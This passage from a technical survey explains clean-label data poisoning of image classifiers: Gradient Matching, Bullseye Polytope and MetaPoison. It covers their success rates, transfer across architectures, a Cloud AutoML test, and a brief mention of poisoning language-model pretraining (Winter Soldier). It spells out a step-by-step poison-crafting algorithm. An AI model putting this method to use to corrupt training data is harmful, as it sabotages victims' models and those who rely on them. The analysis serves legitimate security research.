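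If clean neighbours protect a target, targets that a network classifies easily should be harder to attack. Xu and colleagues tested a similar prediction by training many clean networks and recording how often they classified each test image correctly over the course of training. For 200 randomly chosen images of one CIFAR-10 class, this score had a correlation of −0.511 with Bullseye Polytope's success rate. An average over random targets therefore combines easy cases with hard ones, and an attacker who can choose an ambiguous photograph can expect to do better than the average. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each, they found no consistent relation, and they suspect that the networks had not learned the classes well enough for the score to mean much.

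Bullseye Polytope fails far less often when the attacker knows the victim's pretrained network and can place many poisons. In 2026 tests by Han and colleagues, it succeeded in 95–100% of trials, while Feature Collision succeeded in 15–35% under the same conditions. They ran 20 trials at each of three perturbation bounds, the smallest of which was 8 out of 255. The attacks used 500 poisons instead of five, and the attacker could calculate exactly where the poisons' mean would lie in the victim's feature space, so the tests do not separate the effect of more poisons from the effect of knowing the network.

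## How does Gradient Matching craft poisons for a network trained from scratch?

Bullseye Polytope needs a feature space that is already trained, and a network trained from scratch doesn't start with one. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) tested Feature Collision on networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and it failed every time at every budget. Gradient Matching uses the gradient instead, because the gradient determines every parameter update from the random start to the last epoch.

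### The example the attacker may not use

If the attacker could add anything to the training set, the simplest attack would be to add the otter photograph with the label "Labrador". The loss on this example is the adversarial loss, and training would lower it because deep networks can fit even arbitrary labels. Whenever the example appeared in a batch, its gradient would move the parameters toward the attacker's goal, regardless of the network's architecture or initialization.

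The clean-label condition forbids this example. But an image affects training only through the gradient it produces. If photographs of Labradors with correct labels produced the same gradient as the mislabeled otter, training on them would have the same effect. Geiping and colleagues write the ideal as

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t,\theta),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

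for every $\theta$ that the victim's network passes through during training. The left side is the gradient of the forbidden example, and the right side is the average gradient of the $P$ poisons.

### Matching direction and not size

No set of poisons can achieve this for every $\theta$, because gradients vary greatly in size over the course of training. The attacker therefore settles for less. The two gradients only have to point in the same direction, and the attacker checks this at only one $\theta$, the parameters of a surrogate that has already been through training on clean data. Write $g^t$ for the gradient of the target with the intended label and $g^p(\delta)$ for the sum of the poisons' gradients. The attacker minimizes

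$$\mathcal{B}(\delta,\theta) = 1 - \frac{\langle g^t,\; g^p(\delta)\rangle}{\|g^t\|\;\|g^p(\delta)\|}$$

The fraction is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so $\mathcal{B}$ ranges from 0 to 2.

To see why direction is enough, consider one small training step of size $\alpha$ on the poisons. To a first approximation, it changes the adversarial loss to

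$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta-\alpha g^p) \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - \alpha\,\langle g^t, g^p\rangle$$

The loss falls whenever the angle between the gradients is less than 90 degrees. A shorter poison gradient makes it fall more slowly, but the small decreases add up over the victim's thousands of training steps. Geiping and colleagues extend this reasoning to a formal result about whole training runs, assuming the gradients stay aligned.

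Matching the gradient's size too would also make the attacker's problem harder. A trained surrogate has a low loss on a correctly labeled Labrador, which usually means a small gradient. The otter labeled "Labrador" has a high loss and a large gradient. To produce gradients that large, the poisons would need a high loss under their own correct label, which is hard to achieve with faint perturbations.

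Geiping and colleagues tested this choice on a ResNet-18 with a budget of 1% and a bound of 16. Replacing the cosine with the squared distance between the gradients lowered the success rate from 91.25% to 61.25%. But the squared distance worked better in versions of the ResNet-18 with a base width below 16 channels, compared with the usual 64. The researchers suggest that the cosine version can use the greater capacity of wide networks.

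The objective uses the sum of the poisons' gradients, so no single poison's gradient has to match the target gradient. One can point in a somewhat different direction if the others cancel the difference. Bullseye Polytope allows similar freedom by using the mean of the poisons' feature vectors.

### A worked example with two pixels

Logistic regression is small enough to work through by hand. Take an "image" $x$ with two pixel values and a classifier with one weight for each. The score is $w^\top x$, and the probability of class 1 is $q = 1/(1+e^{-w^\top x})$. For an image with label 1, the loss is $-\log q$ and its gradient with respect to the weights is

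$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L} = (q-1)\,x$$

Let the trained weights be (1, −1). The target is (0, 2), which has a score of −2, so the classifier gives it a 12% probability of belonging to class 1. The attacker wants it in class 1. The target with that label is the forbidden example, and its gradient is −0.88 × (0, 2) = (0, −1.76). Training subtracts the gradient, so a step of size $s$ on this example would raise the second weight by 1.76$s$ and the target's score by 3.52$s$.

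The attacker's base image, (2, 0), clearly belongs to class 1, and the network assigns that class a probability of 88%. The image's gradient is −0.12 × (2, 0) = (−0.24, 0), which is at right angles to the target's gradient, so the alignment is 0. Training on the base image changes only the first weight, and the target's first pixel value is 0, so the target's score does not change.

Now let the attacker change each pixel value by up to 0.5. The best choice is to lower the first value and raise the second, which gives (1.5, 0.5). The classifier still puts this image in class 1, with a probability of 73%, so its label remains correct. The gradient is now −0.27 × (1.5, 0.5) = (−0.40, −0.13), and the alignment is

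$$\frac{0.13 \times 1.76}{0.43 \times 1.76} \approx 0.32$$

where 0.43 is the length of the poison's gradient, and the rounded figures slightly understate the result. A training step of size $s$ raises the weights by 0.40$s$ and 0.13$s$, and this raises the target's score by about 0.27$s$. That is roughly a thirteenth of the effect of the forbidden example, but the victim repeats the step in every epoch and the attacker can add more poisons.

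In logistic regression, the gradient is always a multiple of the image, so the attacker can improve the alignment only by making the poison's pixels more like the target's. Perfect alignment would require an image such as (0, 1), which this classifier puts in the other class.

A deep network has many more weights through which the gradients can align, about 11 million in a ResNet-18. Each layer's gradient depends on the layer's inputs and on the error signal from the layers above. Small changes to thousands of pixel values can shift both, so a poison's gradient can partly match the otter's while the image still looks like a Labrador.

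The perturbation bound prevents the poison from becoming an otter. Geiping and colleagues point out that with a single poison and no effective bound, the attacker's problem is to reconstruct an image from the direction of its gradient. Earlier work on privacy had shown that minimizing the same kind of cosine loss can recover the image, so an unbounded search can lead back to the forbidden example.

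### The algorithm

For a given target and intended class, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Take a surrogate network that has finished training on clean data, and freeze its parameters.
2. Compute the gradient of the target with the intended label. It stays the same throughout, because the parameters no longer change.
3. Choose $P$ training images of the intended class as base images.
4. Add a random perturbation within the bound to each base image.
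5. Randomly shift, crop and perhaps flip the poisons, as a victim's data augmentation would, and compute $\mathcal{B}$.
6. Calculate how each pixel value affects $\mathcal{B}$, change the values to reduce it, and clip any change that exceeds the bound.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 until they have run 250 times.
8. Start again from step 4 with a new random perturbation, for a total of eight runs, and keep the set of poisons with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$.

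For step 6, the attacker uses signed Adam, a variant of the Adam optimizer that uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. The step size decreases over the run. The attacker differentiates twice, first with respect to the weights to get the poisons' gradient, and then with respect to the pixels to find how changing them would change that gradient.

When Geiping and colleagues cut the poison optimization from 250 steps to 50, the success rate fell from 91.25% to 40%. Training the surrogate for only 20 epochs could be enough at a bound of 16, but at a bound of 8 the attack kept improving with longer training.

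Step 8 takes little compute because the attacker compares the eight sets by their alignment at the surrogate's parameters instead of training a victim on each. However, the set with the best alignment there may not work best on a new network.

*Winter Soldier* (2025) applies the same objective to the pretraining of language models, with a secret sequence of text in place of the otter. The attacker looks for other sequences whose gradient matches that of the secret one and inserts only those into the training data. Text consists of discrete tokens, which cannot change by small amounts as pixel values can, so the attacker optimizes a probability distribution over tokens and then samples from it.

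### MetaPoison and the cost of looking ahead

Before Gradient Matching, MetaPoison was the only clean-label attack that had worked on deep networks trained from scratch. Huang and colleagues approximate the two-level problem by simulating a short stretch of training. Starting from some parameters $\theta_0$, the attacker takes two training steps on data that include the poisons, and then asks how the pixels should change to lower the adversarial loss at the end:

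$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta_0,\delta),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta_1,\delta),\qquad \delta\leftarrow\delta-\beta\,\nabla_\delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)$$

Here $\beta$ is the step size for the poisons. Huang and colleagues argue that the first few steps capture most of the useful gradient.

Poisons computed on a single surrogate network at one epoch failed to steer newly initialized networks, so the attack averages the adversarial loss over 24 networks, each at a different epoch. After every update of the poisons, each network trains for one more epoch, and a network that reaches the end of its schedule starts again from random parameters.

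The first-order formula for the adversarial loss shows how the two attacks are related. An attacker who simulates one training step on the poisons alone, and ignores the curvature of the loss, lowers the adversarial loss by increasing the inner product of $g^t$ and $g^p$. Gradient Matching does this with both gradients scaled to length one. It uses only one network and needs neither a second simulated step nor clean images in the calculation.

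The difference in computation is large. Geiping and colleagues count three passes through the dataset for each of MetaPoison's 60 updates and each of its 24 networks, two simulated and one to advance the network. They double this to allow for differentiating through the simulated steps, which gives 8,640 epochs. They then add 253 epochs for training the networks to their starting points, for the total of 8,893 mentioned earlier. The starting points are at epochs 0 to 23, which add up to 276, so the total should be 8,916, but the error is too small to affect the comparison.

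The Gradient Matching paper estimates that optimizing the poisons takes about as much computation as one epoch of training. The attacker processes only the poisons, so the amount of computation depends on the poison budget. With 250 steps and eight runs, a budget of 0.05% is equivalent to exactly one pass through the dataset, which fits the ImageNet experiments. The 1% budget used for CIFAR-10 is equivalent to 20 passes, and each takes more computation than an ordinary training pass because of the double differentiation. Training the surrogate adds to this, but the total is still a small fraction of the computation MetaPoison needs.

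Huang and colleagues report that crafting 500 poisons on CIFAR-10 takes about six GPU-hours, which is practical. Their standard network had only six layers, though, and the compute required grows with the size of both the network and the dataset. Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison would need more than 500 GPU-days for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

MetaPoison showed that the goal was attainable, succeeding in 40–90% of cases with a budget of 1%, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. The poisons had a bound of 8 and also a slight shift in colour. Most of these victims trained without data augmentation, the random crops and flips that make poisoning harder.

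### Four attacks on networks trained from scratch

Geiping and colleagues tested whether the gradient objective itself makes the difference by replacing it with the objective of Feature Collision or Bullseye Polytope and keeping the rest of their procedure. They ran MetaPoison with its original code. Schwarzschild and colleagues compared the attacks independently in their 2021 benchmark. All the victim networks in the table were trained from scratch.

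| Victim and dataset | Bound | Gradient Matching | Bullseye Polytope | Feature Collision | MetaPoison | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 32 | 86.25% | 78.75% | 52.5% | 35% (bound 16) | Geiping and colleagues |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 16 | 90% | 3.75% | 1.25% | 42.5% | Geiping and colleagues |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 45% | 3% | 0% | – | Schwarzschild and colleagues |
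| VGG-16, TinyImageNet | 8 | 32% | 44% | 4% | – | Schwarzschild and colleagues |

On the ResNet-18, the two feature-space objectives almost never worked, while Gradient Matching succeeded in nine cases out of ten. The comparison with MetaPoison is less fair because Geiping and colleagues used larger networks than its developers had, and a different limit on the perturbations. MetaPoison did worse on the ConvNet at a bound of 32 than at 16, and they concede that this may be because its settings were tuned for a bound of 8 with the colour shift.

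Bullseye Polytope's 78.75% on the ConvNet is surprising for an attack that supposedly needs a fixed feature space. The final layer offers a partial explanation. Let $W$ be its weights, $q$ the vector of predicted probabilities for an image $x$, and $e_y$ the vector with a 1 in the position of the label and 0 elsewhere. The gradient with respect to $W$ is

$$\nabla_W \mathcal{L} = (q-e_y)\,\phi(x)^\top$$

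A poison with the same feature vector as the target has the same $q$ and already carries the intended label, so its final-layer gradient is identical to that of the forbidden example. This perfect feature collision does not account for the gradients in the other layers, whereas the Gradient Matching objective includes every layer. Geiping and colleagues also cite other researchers' suggestion that earlier attacks may align gradients as a side effect.

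The final layer makes up a larger share of a shallow network, and the features probably differ less between training runs. The ConvNet test also allowed perturbations twice as large as those allowed in the ResNet-18 test, so depth may not explain the entire gap.

On TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope did better than Gradient Matching. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran only 25 trials of each attack, with standard errors of nearly ten percentage points, so the 12-point difference may be due to chance. But Bullseye Polytope's 44% success rate is clearly well above zero. Xu and colleagues found the two attacks about equally strong on this dataset. Averaged over their six groups of targets, Gradient Matching succeeded in about 67% of trials and Bullseye Polytope in about 62%.

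On CIFAR-10 with a VGG-13, Xu and colleagues found the usual large gap between Bullseye Polytope and Gradient Matching. Bullseye Polytope succeeded about two thirds of the time against the targets that clean networks classified least consistently, and almost never against the rest. Gradient Matching always succeeded against the least consistent targets, and succeeded in 78–97% of trials against targets of middling consistency. Feature-space poisons like Bullseye Polytope's can work against a network trained from scratch, but on CIFAR-10 they mostly work when the target is already close to being misclassified. It is unclear why they do so much better on TinyImageNet.

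Gradient Matching succeeded more often in a 2026 rerun than in the 2021 benchmark. Han and colleagues trained ResNet-18 victims from scratch without any defence, and the attack succeeded in 75% of 20 trials at a bound of 8, 95% at 16 and 100% at 22. The benchmark success rate at a bound of 8 was 45%, although both groups used 500 poisons and trained the victims for 200 epochs. With 20 trials, the standard error is about ten points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

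### Easy targets, hard targets and several targets

As with Bullseye Polytope, success depends heavily on the target. Xu and colleagues ran Gradient Matching on 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes, with each of the nine other classes as the intended class, and trained eight victims for each of the 900 attacks. The average success rate was 78.94%. All eight victims assigned the target to the intended class in 58.67% of the attacks, and at most three did in 17.44%.

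The researchers then picked the 50 aeroplanes that clean networks had classified most consistently during training and the 50 they had classified least consistently. The attack succeeded in 47.28% of trials on the most consistent group and 93.83% on the least consistent. When the researchers picked targets this way from all ten classes, the clean network already output the intended class, without any poisoning, for 1,135 of the 9,000 pairs of target and intended class. For aeroplanes chosen at random, the consistency score correlated only weakly with the success rate (−0.144), much more weakly than for Bullseye Polytope.

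The difference in success rate between easy and hard targets grows as the budget shrinks. For photographs of dogs, Xu and colleagues found that a budget of 1% gave success rates of 96% for the consistently classified targets and 99% for the others. With a budget of 0.1%, or 50 poisons, the rates were 26% and 66%.

A larger budget helps little once the attack on one target is reliable. Geiping and colleagues measured success rates of 90%, 95% and 90% with budgets of 1%, 4% and 6%. Attacking several targets at once is much harder. With the budget fixed at 1%, the success rate per target fell to 65% for two targets and 36.25% for four. With 16 targets and a budget of 4%, it was 18%.

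These targets were unrelated photographs of the same class, so their gradients had little in common, yet the gradient from one set of poisons had to align with all of them. An attack on a whole class would need something that makes the gradients of that class's images more alike.

### ImageNet

The attack takes little enough computation that Geiping and colleagues could test it on ImageNet. They used a public network as the surrogate, computed the poisons in less than four GPU-hours, and had to train ImageNet classifiers only to test the attack. With a budget of 0.05%, or about 640 photographs, and a bound of 8, newly trained ResNet-18 networks classified the target as the intended class 80% of the time. The attack also worked on other common architectures, including MobileNet-v2 and ResNet-50, at a budget of 0.1% and a bound of 16.

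The 80% success rate is eight networks out of ten, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Training on ImageNet takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained only one victim for each of ten pairs of target and intended class, compared with eight per pair on CIFAR-10. They chose the pairs at random. Besides the otter and the Labrador, these included a burrito to be classified as a plunger and a warthog to be classified as a bib, so the attack does not seem to require classes that look alike.

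A victim who scrapes the web might collect only some of the poisons. Geiping and colleagues simulated this by removing a random part of the victim's training data, clean images and poisons alike. The attack succeeded in all five runs when half of the data was missing and in three of five when 70% was missing. When the surrogate had also trained on only a random part of the data, the attack succeeded in four of five runs and three of five, respectively. Five runs are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that the attack does not depend on every poison reaching the victim.

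An attacker who spread the poisons over several classes would not have to alter half of a single ImageNet class. Huang and colleagues tried this with MetaPoison on CIFAR-10, using poisons from all ten classes to make the network assign a photograph of a bird to a class of their choice. They succeeded 40–50% of the time, but had to alter 10% of the training set, 200 times the share that Gradient Matching altered on ImageNet.

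## Why do poisons made on one model work on another that the attacker never sees?

Gradient Matching aligns gradients at a single set of parameters, those of a fully trained surrogate. The victim starts from different, random parameters, passes through about 15,600 more sets of parameters while training on CIFAR-10, and may never come near the surrogate's. Yet the same 500 poisons usually work on newly initialized networks. Geiping and colleagues explain this with a theorem about gradient descent (Proposition 1) and with measurements taken during training. The theorem's conclusion that each training step lowers the adversarial loss is correct once an inverted fraction is corrected, but its conclusion about where training ends up does not hold as stated.

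### When a training step helps the attacker

At step $k$, let $g_k$ be the gradient of the victim's whole training loss, $g^t_k$ the gradient of the adversarial loss at the same parameters, and $\gamma_k$ the angle between them. The victim changes the parameters by $-\alpha_k g_k$, where $\alpha_k$ is the step size. When $\gamma_k$ is below 90 degrees, this update is guaranteed to lower the adversarial loss only if $\alpha_k$ is small enough.

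To find out how short, assume that the adversarial gradient cannot change too abruptly: when the parameters move a distance $d$, it changes by at most $Md$, for some constant $M$. The adversarial loss after the step then satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^{k+1}) \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^{k}) - \alpha_k \langle g^t_k, g_k\rangle + \frac{M}{2}\,\alpha_k^2\,\|g_k\|^2$$

The middle term is the first-order gain for the attacker, and the last term is the most that curvature can take back. Writing the inner product as $\|g^t_k\|\,\|g_k\|\cos\gamma_k$ and comparing the two terms shows that the loss falls if $\cos\gamma_k>0$ and

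$$\alpha_k M < 2\cos\gamma_k\,\frac{\|g^t_k\|}{\|g_k\|}$$

The ratio makes sense because, when the training gradient is long and the adversarial gradient is short, the attacker's goal is close and a normal training step can overshoot it.

The proof in the *Witches' Brew* paper reaches the same condition without the factor 2, which is stricter than necessary but valid. But the proposition puts the training gradient on the top of the ratio instead of the bottom, and a one-parameter example that is not in the paper shows that this version fails. Suppose the adversarial loss is $(w-1)^2/2$, so $M=1$. At $w=0.9$ the adversarial gradient is −0.1. If the training gradient there is −1, the cosine between the two gradients is 1, and the printed condition allows steps of almost 10. But a step of 0.5 moves $w$ to 1.4 and raises the adversarial loss from 0.005 to 0.08. The condition derived above allows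 only steps below 0.2.

### Falling loss, wrong destination

According to the proposition, the adversarial gradient also shrinks to zero if the cosine stays above some fixed positive number from some step onward. The victim would then converge to a stationary point of the adversarial loss.

Another small example, also not from the paper, contradicts this. The training loss is $w^2/2$, with its minimum at 0, and the adversarial loss is $(w-1)^2/2$, with its minimum at 1. The victim starts at $w=-1$ and trains with a step size of 0.5, so each step halves $w$.

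| Step | $w$ | Cosine | Adversarial loss | Size of adversarial gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.125 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.78 | 1.25 |
| 3 | −0.125 | 1 | 0.63 | 1.125 |
| Limit | 0 | – | 0.5 | 1 |

At every step, the gradients are perfectly aligned, the corrected condition holds, and the adversarial loss falls. But training stops at the minimum of the training loss, where the adversarial gradient still has size 1.

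The printed condition would rule out steps of 0.5 here, but the claim still fails under it. The shorter steps $\alpha_k=|w_k|/(2|w_k-1|)$ satisfy the condition, and $w$ still tends to 0, only more slowly.

The proof goes wrong by treating the upper limit on the step size as if it were the step size. An upper limit prevents overshooting but doesn't guarantee progress. If each step is at most a fraction $\beta<1$ of the limit derived above, adding up the decreases gives only

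$$\sum_{k} \alpha_k\|g_k\|\;\|g^t_k\|\cos\gamma_k \;\le\; \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^0)-\inf \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}}{1-\beta}$$

Here $\alpha_k\|g_k\|$ is the distance the parameters move in step $k$. If the total distance they move is infinite, the adversarial gradient must come arbitrarily close to zero, but it need not if the total is finite. The claim becomes true with the extra condition that $\alpha_k\|g_k\|\ge c\,\|g^t_k\|$ for some fixed $c>0$, so that no step is too short compared with the adversarial gradient. This condition is hard to meet when the victim's training gradient shrinks as the network fits its data.

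The attack doesn't need to converge to a zero gradient. It succeeds if the adversarial loss on the otter drops below $\log 2\approx 0.69$, because the network then gives "Labrador" a probability of more than one half. Success depends on how far the loss has to fall before the victim's training settles, and this differs between targets.

Xu and colleagues started from a clean network, took a single step along the adversarial gradient, and recorded the smallest step size that changed the target's class to the intended one. For photographs of ships, this "poisoning distance" averaged 0.085 for the intended class that was easiest to induce, where Gradient Matching succeeded 93% of the time, and 0.119 for the hardest, where it succeeded 67%. The order was the same in eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, all except cats and horses.

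### The clean images pull the other way

The proposition concerns the gradient of the whole training loss, but the attacker shapes only the poisons' share of it:

$$g_k=\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{\text{clean } i}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_i+\sum_{\text{poisons } i}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_i\Big)$$

Training on correctly labeled otter images generally makes the model less likely to classify the otter photograph as "Labrador". Following the full gradient therefore lowers the adversarial loss only where the poisons' contribution outweighs that of the clean images. The clean images contribute little at the surrogate's parameters, because training has already brought the sum of their gradients close to zero. This may be one reason attacks tend to improve when the surrogate trains for longer. A victim early in its training still has large clean gradients, and the attacker cannot calculate from the surrogate's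 parameters which contribution is larger for the victim.

Geiping and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on clean data and another on poisoned data. They computed the cosine between each mini-batch's gradient and the adversarial gradient, then averaged it over each epoch. In the first phase of training, the average was positive for both networks. It stayed positive for the poisoned network until the end of training but turned negative for the clean one, so normal training was making the clean network less likely to classify the otter as a Labrador.

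This is the most direct evidence for the mechanism, because it comes from the victim's own path through parameter space. It doesn't show that every training step helped the attacker. At a budget of 1%, about 28% of random batches of 128 images contain no poison, and training on those batches presumably works against the attacker. The proposition also assumes plain gradient descent on the full dataset, but the victims trained on mini-batches with momentum and weight decay.

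The researchers also checked the step condition during training. Nobody knows $M$ for a real network, so they replaced $\alpha_k M$ with 1, arguing that gradient descent converges only when this product is below 1. The check is rough because that argument is about the curvature of the training loss, while the condition involves the curvature of the adversarial loss.

Geiping and colleagues point out that, with no perturbation bound, a poison could turn into the forbidden example, whose gradient matches at every set of parameters and in every architecture. A poison within the bound goes only part of the way. The more its alignment comes from features that any network would pick up from an otter, rather than from quirks of one surrogate, the better it should carry over to other models. If so, a looser bound should help most when the victim is least like the surrogate, and results from different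 architectures fit that prediction.

### Crops and flips

A victim who augments the data almost never trains on the poisons exactly as the attacker made them. In Geiping and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the victim padded each image with four blank pixels on every side, cut out a random 32 × 32 window, and mirrored the result half the time. This allows 81 positions and two orientations, or 162 versions of each image, so most poisons never appear in their original form over 40 epochs.

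Poisons made without data augmentation succeeded every time against victim models trained without it, at a perturbation bound of 16 and a poison budget of 1%. Their success rate fell to 32.5% when the victims did use augmentation, evidently because the perturbations had fitted one exact alignment of pixels.

This is why the attacker also shifts, crops and flips the poisons while computing them. With $\tau_i$ for the random transformation of poison $i$, each optimization step uses the gradient of

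$$\mathcal{L}\big(F(\tau_i(x_i+\delta_i),\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

in place of the loss on the unmoved image. To update $\delta_i$, the attacker has to differentiate through $\tau_i$. This works because a shift, crop or flip followed by resampling makes each new pixel a weighted average of nearby old ones. If a new pixel is 0.7 times one old pixel plus 0.3 times its neighbour, the derivative flows back to them in the same proportions. Over 250 steps with different draws, only perturbations that work in many positions survive.

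With this differentiable augmentation, the success rate against victims who augment rose to 91.25%. An ensemble of eight surrogates without it reached 78.75% and required roughly eight times as much surrogate training. The paper's table probably misprints the victims in the ensemble test as not augmenting. If the table were right, the ensemble would have done worse than a single surrogate under the same conditions, and the paper's conclusion that augmentation can replace an ensemble would not follow. The standard errors for the 32.5% and 78.75% rates are large, about 12 percentage points each.

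The attacker's augmentation has to resemble the victim's. *Data Taggants* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) adapts Gradient Matching so that a dataset's owner can detect whether someone has trained a model on it. The owner makes ten secret images of random noise, assigns each a random ImageNet class, and alters 0.1% of the dataset so that networks trained on it will associate each noise image with its assigned class. The owner then checks how often a suspect network ranks the assigned class among its top ten out of 1,000, which would happen about 1% of the time by chance.

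The owner and the suspect used the same small vision transformer, a type of network that cuts an image into patches and relates every patch to every other. When they also used the same augmentation, the assigned class reached the top ten 100% of the time with a simple recipe and 87.5% of the time with a heavier one. The rate fell to 32.5% when the owner used the simple recipe and the suspect the heavier one, and to 15% when they swapped recipes. So using the heavier augmentation to make the poisons isn't enough to ensure that they work on a model trained with the simple one.

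Other differences in training matter less. In *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) made Gradient Matching poisons on a ResNet-18 at a bound of 16 and a budget of 1%. The poisons succeeded 73.1% of the time against victims trained with stochastic gradient descent and 80.2% against victims trained with Adam. Both figures are below the roughly 90% in the original paper, which He and colleagues attribute to training their victims for 160 epochs instead of 40. Longer training can't be the whole explanation, since Han and colleagues trained their victims for even longer and still measured a higher success rate at the same bound.

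### Other convolutional networks

Transferring poisons to a different architecture is harder because its parameters do not correspond to the surrogate's, so the attacker has to hope that both networks respond to the poisons similarly. Research on adversarial examples gives some reason to expect this. It shows that an attack made on one model loses less strength on another when the two models' gradients are well aligned.

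In the table, the results at a bound of 8 come from Geiping and colleagues, who ran 100 trials for each, and the results at a bound of 16 come from He and colleagues. All the experiments used CIFAR-10 with a poison budget of 1%.

| Surrogates | Bound | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 | Pretrained vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 8 | 45% | 36% | 8% | – |
| Four ResNet-18s | 8 | 55% | 37% | 7% | – |
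| Two ResNet-18s, two MobileNet-V2s, two VGG11s | 8 | 49% | 38% | 35% | – |
| One ResNet-18 | 16 | 73.1% | 68.5% | 42.9% | 36.2% |
| One ResNet-18, sharpness-aware | 16 | 80.1% | 75.2% | 47.6% | 41.5% |

Poisons made on a single ResNet-18 keep most of their effect on MobileNet-V2, a smaller network that also uses shortcut connections between layers. At a perturbation bound of 8, they almost never work on VGG11, an older design without shortcut connections. Using three more ResNet-18s as surrogates makes no difference on VGG11, so a noisy estimate from a single surrogate doesn't explain the failure. Adding VGG11s to the surrogate ensemble raises the success rate from 8% to 35%.

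Geiping and colleagues show that a mixed ensemble lets one poisoned dataset compromise all three architectures, but the ensemble contained every architecture it was tested on. The result is useful to an attacker who can narrow the victim's choice to a short list. It is weak evidence about architectures outside that list, for which the 8% figure is a more relevant warning.

The perturbation bound seems to matter more than the ensemble. With a bound of 16 instead of 8, poisons made on one ResNet-18 reached 42.9% on VGG11. That is a fivefold increase, while the rates on the other two networks less than doubled, as the limiting case would suggest. The comparison is not exact because the two groups trained their victim models differently.

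He and colleagues tried to improve transfer without an ensemble. Victims trained on the same poisons end up at different parameters, so they optimize the poisons for a bad case near the surrogate's parameters $\theta$. The attacker moves a distance of 0.05 in the direction that raises the adversarial loss fastest,

$$\hat v = 0.05\,\frac{g^t}{\|g^t\|}$$

and computes the target's gradient at $\theta+\hat v$ instead of $\theta$. The rest of the attack stays the same. The idea is to favour poisons whose effect does not depend on landing at one exact point, and it takes only one additional gradient calculation.

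The gains on the four architectures were 5 to 7 percentage points. With 50 repetitions, none of these is conclusive by itself, though all are in the same direction. The reasoning also covers only part of the problem, because a VGG11 and a ResNet-18 have different parameters and so aren't near each other in parameter space. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly account for a change of architecture.

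### Google's Cloud AutoML

Geiping and colleagues ran a real black-box test on Cloud AutoML, a Google service that trained an image classifier on any dataset a customer uploaded, without revealing the network or how it was trained. They used ImageNet and their otter image, with a ResNet-18 as the surrogate. Huang and colleagues had already poisoned the service's classifier on CIFAR-10 with MetaPoison.

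AutoML accepted at most a million images, so the experiment used up to 950 from each class. AutoML trained five models on them, and each reached 69% accuracy on clean images. All five models ranked "Labrador retriever" among the top five classes for the otter, but only one ranked it first.

That is one success in five by the definition of success used for the other experiments. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. The top-five result is encouraging for an attacker, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how highly an AutoML model trained on clean data would rank "Labrador" for the same otter. That model might also rank it highly, because both animals are brown and furry.

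The test conditions also favored the attacker. The perturbation bound was 32, four times the bound in the first otter example, and at a budget of 0.1% nearly every Labrador photograph that Google received was a poison. The test shows that poisons can influence a commercial system whose workings the attacker doesn't know, but not that they do so reliably.

### Vision transformers

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks, which were standard in 2020. Vision transformers have since become common, but there is little evidence on whether Gradient Matching poisons transfer to them.

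The 36.2% that He and colleagues measured on a vision transformer is not far below their result for VGG11. But their transformer was pretrained, so it started with features learned from clean data, and the test changed both the architecture and how the victim trains.

Bouaziz and colleagues trained transformers and ResNets from scratch on ImageNet and tested transfer in both directions, with mismatched augmentation in every test. When poisons made on a ResNet-18 were used on three sizes of transformer, the assigned class ranked in the top ten for 7.5–10% of the noise images and first for none. When poisons made on the smallest transformer were used on three ResNets, the assigned class ranked in the top ten for 10–12.5%. In four of these six pairings, exactly one of the ten noise images succeeded in every run, so a single easy image may account for much of the effect.

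Poisons often transferred much better within a model family than across families. On the largest transformer, poisons made on transformers of any size reached 47.5–60%, compared with 10% for those made on the ResNet-18. On the smallest transformer there was hardly any difference, and even poisons made on an identical network reached only 12.5%.

These figures probably understate what an attacker with one target could do. Ten images shared a budget of 0.1% of the dataset, so each had about 0.01% or less, and an extra term in the objective kept the perturbations hard to see. The choice of images also mattered. Bouaziz and colleagues replaced the noise with real test photographs, which is closer to an actual attack. The assigned class then never came first and reached the top ten in only 27.5% of cases, even though the attacker and victim used the same transformer and augmentation.

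More recent work on transformers has focused on backdoors, and the results conflict. *IU* (2026) describes a backdoor whose trigger the attacker generates with a pretrained convolutional network. The backdoor transferred well to another convolutional network but only partly to a vision transformer, where it succeeded 75.4% of the time with 0.62% of the training data poisoned. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) reports success rates typically above 90% on transformers, even when the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture.

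Both of these attacks use a trigger at test time, unlike Gradient Matching. Their high success rates show that an attacker who worked on another network can manipulate a transformer's training, but they don't show whether Gradient Matching can do the same. The evidence for Gradient Matching on transformers still comes mainly from 2023 and 2024.

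## How does Sleeper Agent plant a trigger that never appears in the training data?

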